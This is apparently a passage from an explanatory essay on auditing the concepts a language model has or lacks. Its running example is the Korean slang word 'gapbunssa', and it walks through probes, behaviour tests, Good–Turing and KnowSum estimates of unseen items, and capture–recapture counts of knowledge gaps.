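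With a list, we can also ask the model about each concept in turn, which is better than asking it to produce the list. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked language models 3,000 times to name 50 human diseases and checked the answers against the Disease Ontology. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters named 1,777 different diseases, about 15% of the total. This count is a poor measure of what the model had learned, because models keep repeating common examples such as asthma and Alzheimer's disease. Li, Xin and colleagues also acknowledge that knowing the name of a disease is different from understanding it.

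### Telling omitted concepts from unlearned ones

If gapbunssa is on the company's list but has no feature in the dictionary, the company can train a probe to detect the concept in the model's activations. It can also run a behaviour test, which checks whether the model can define the word or use it correctly.

If the company trained a probe on messages with and without gapbunssa, the probe, like a feature, could respond only to the spelling. It would be better to train the probe on descriptions of conversations that suddenly go quiet and of other embarrassing moments, none of which contain the word. The company would then test it on short sentences such as "That was so gapbunssa" and on the same sentences with other slang words. If the probe responds only to the sentences with gapbunssa, the model has probably connected the word with its meaning.

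| Probe | Behaviour test | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | An omitted concept |
| Succeeds | Fails | An omitted concept that the model can't express or use, or a probe that responds to something else |
| Fails | Succeeds | An omitted concept that the probe missed, or a model that guessed from the context |
| Fails | Fails | Probably an unlearned concept |

The third row can occur because a probe reads one layer and may have too few examples, or because the model doesn't represent the concept in a way that a simple classifier can read. The last row includes "probably" because a failed test is weaker evidence than a successful test with good controls.

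Behaviour tests can underestimate what a model knows. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares the grammatical knowledge a chat model shows in its probabilities with what it can express when prompted, and calls the difference the "inarticulate gap". In the languages with the most training data, the gap was 47 percentage points for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and 7 points for the 27-billion-parameter one. An auditor of a small model should therefore ask it to define gapbunssa and also compare the probabilities it gives to correct and incorrect uses of the word.

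A score close to zero can also hide partial learning. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models on games but excluded every reply to check from the training loss. At the end of training, one such model still put about half its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a model with ordinary training. But when there was more than one legal reply, its highest-ranked legal move matched the one played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model and 30% for guessing. The model had learned a lot about which replies were good without learning that it had to respond to the check.

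When Marosi and Antal put the missing replies back into the training loss, their models learned the skill with a small fraction of the data that a new model would need. A control rule of equal difficulty, which mixed up the labels of the correct moves, took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn as the real skill, so the models' head start was mostly specific to that skill. Among models that all scored near the bottom, the score barely predicted which would learn faster. It ordered pairs of models correctly 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

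As a third test, the company could compare learning speeds by training one copy of its model on messages that use gapbunssa correctly and another on messages that give it an arbitrary meaning. If the first copy learned much faster, the original model probably already knew something relevant. This would be weaker evidence than in chess, because gapbunssa is made from pieces of three ordinary words, and knowing those words could help a model learn it. A model can also infer a good deal about check from other chess moves, but it often can't infer a slang word's meaning from the rest of the language.

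If the tests suggest an unlearned concept, the company may need to add both explanations of the word and examples to the training data, then test the model again.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

No list or set of tests is complete, but statistical methods can sometimes estimate how much is left to find. The best known is the Good–Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to his wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing and notes that it is most useful for rare items.

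Suppose an auditor picks one random token from each of 10,000 unrelated texts and records the strongest feature at that token. If n₁ features appear exactly once in n observations, then:

estimated probability that the next observation is a new feature = n₁ / n

If 50 features each appear exactly once in 10,000 observations, the estimate is 50/10,000, or 0.5%. This works because, if one observation were removed at random, its feature would be absent from the rest of the sample in 50 cases out of 10,000. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) calls the estimated quantity the missing mass.

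The missing mass is a probability, so it doesn't determine how many features are unseen. It would be 0.5% with 50 unseen features that each had a probability of one in 10,000, or with 5,000 at one in a million each. The observations must also be independent. Counting every active feature in every token would break this condition, because features in the same conversation tend to occur together. Each observation is an entry in the dictionary, so the unseen items can't include a concept that has no feature.

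Li, Xin and colleagues estimate the number of unseen items, using a method they call KnowSum. They ask a model for examples many times, check the answers against outside sources, merge different names for the same thing, and count how often each item appears. If nₛ items appear exactly s times, the basic estimate of how many new items would appear in t times as many further answers is:

new items ≈ t·n₁ − t²·n₂ + t³·n₃ − …

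For example, if 300 items appeared once, 100 twice and 40 three times, and none appeared more often, then doubling the number of answers (t = 1) should add about 300 − 100 + 40 = 240 new items. For larger t, the terms grow so fast that small random variations in the counts dominate the result. KnowSum therefore uses only the first k terms, where k is 6, 8 or 10. To shrink the later terms, it multiplies term s by the probability of at least s successes in k trials with a success rate of 1/(t + 1).

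With t = 100, KnowSum estimates that the Llama model with 70 billion parameters could name 7,564 diseases, more than four times the 1,777 it did name. Including unseen items can also change which model ranks higher. GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o (868 against 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 against 1,189).

These totals are much less certain than they look. Li, Xin and colleagues tested the method by hiding part of their data and predicting how many new theorems it contained. The predictions were accurate, but they extended the data by a factor of three at most, not 100. Some of the published totals also contradict each other. For Mistral 7B, the estimate for human diseases that affect a specific part of the body is 1,723, which is higher than the estimate of 1,276 for human diseases of all kinds. Clearer instructions in the prompt also produce higher totals.

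KnowSum estimates what a model could output if people kept asking, which again excludes what it never learned. Comparing this estimate with a human list gives a rough idea of the size of the gap. The Disease Ontology has 11,872 diseases, and if the estimate for the Llama model is right, the model would not name about 4,300 of them even after 100 times as many further answers as it has already given. The model may recognise some of these if asked directly, so a company in a similar position should test a sample of them with probes and behaviour tests before calling them unlearned.

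Good–Turing can also work outside the dictionary if people supply the observations. Suppose Korean moderators independently send in 1,000 examples of the model misunderstanding a word, and 120 words appear in exactly one report. The chance that the next report is about a new word is then roughly 12%, so it is too early to stop looking. This estimate includes concepts the model never learned, as long as moderators can notice them.

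### Counting gaps with two references

Another method, capture–recapture, uses the overlap between two searches. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging some, releasing them, and checking how many in a second catch have tags. Suppose excess loss finds 200 concepts that the company's model lacks, a list from Korean speakers finds 150, and 60 are on both lists. The speakers found 60 of the 200, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all the gaps, the total is:

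200 × 150 / 60 = 500

The two references together have found 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different gaps, which leaves about 210 that neither has found.

The calculation assumes that finding a gap with one reference doesn't make the other more likely to find it. In practice, both will probably be better at finding fairly common words. Suppose there are 500 gaps and this raises the overlap to 100. The estimate falls to 200 × 150 / 100 = 300. Since the references have found 250 different gaps, the company would expect to find only 50 more, when 250 remain.

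Concepts that neither reference can detect are a worse problem because they don't affect the calculation at all. If another 300 gaps involved words too new for the reference model and unknown to the speakers, the counts would still be 200, 150 and 60, and the estimate would still be 500. So the estimate is best read as the number of gaps that references like these could find.

The estimate can also be too high, because anything that lowers the counted overlap raises it. The overlap will be unusually small if excess loss is best at finding slang and the speakers mostly list proverbs, or if the company doesn't notice that two differently worded entries describe the same gap. False gaps on either list also inflate the total, so someone should check that each gap is real before counting it.

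### Whether another reference only moves the problem

One could object that an auditor who replaces the model's features with another reference only exchanges one incomplete reference for another. A human list contains only what its writers thought of, a benchmark covers only what its questions test, and excess loss reflects only what the reference model can predict.

This is true of each reference on its own, so none of them can prove that a dataset is complete. But the references have different limits. The table shows how each one would deal with three things that the company's model might not know.

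| What the model lacks | Excess loss against a Korean model | An existing benchmark | A slang list from Korean speakers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gapbunssa | Found if the Korean model learned it | Found only if enough questions use it | Found |
| A word that teenagers coined last month | Missed | Missed | Found if one of the speakers has heard it |
| An unwritten rule, such as that ending a short reply with a full stop signals annoyance | Found if it affects what people write next | Probably missed | Probably missed, because it isn't a word |

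A concept stays hidden only if every reference misses it, so an additional reference helps most when it fails for different reasons than the others. Many of the tools described here use a language model. EvalTree uses one to describe questions, AutoDetect uses one to write and mark them, and Bohacek and colleagues use one to match categories with features. Language models tend to make the same errors, so all three tools could easily overlook the same Korean word. If the company can afford only one reference besides its feature audit, a few Korean speakers reading real chats would probably be better than another tool built on a language model.
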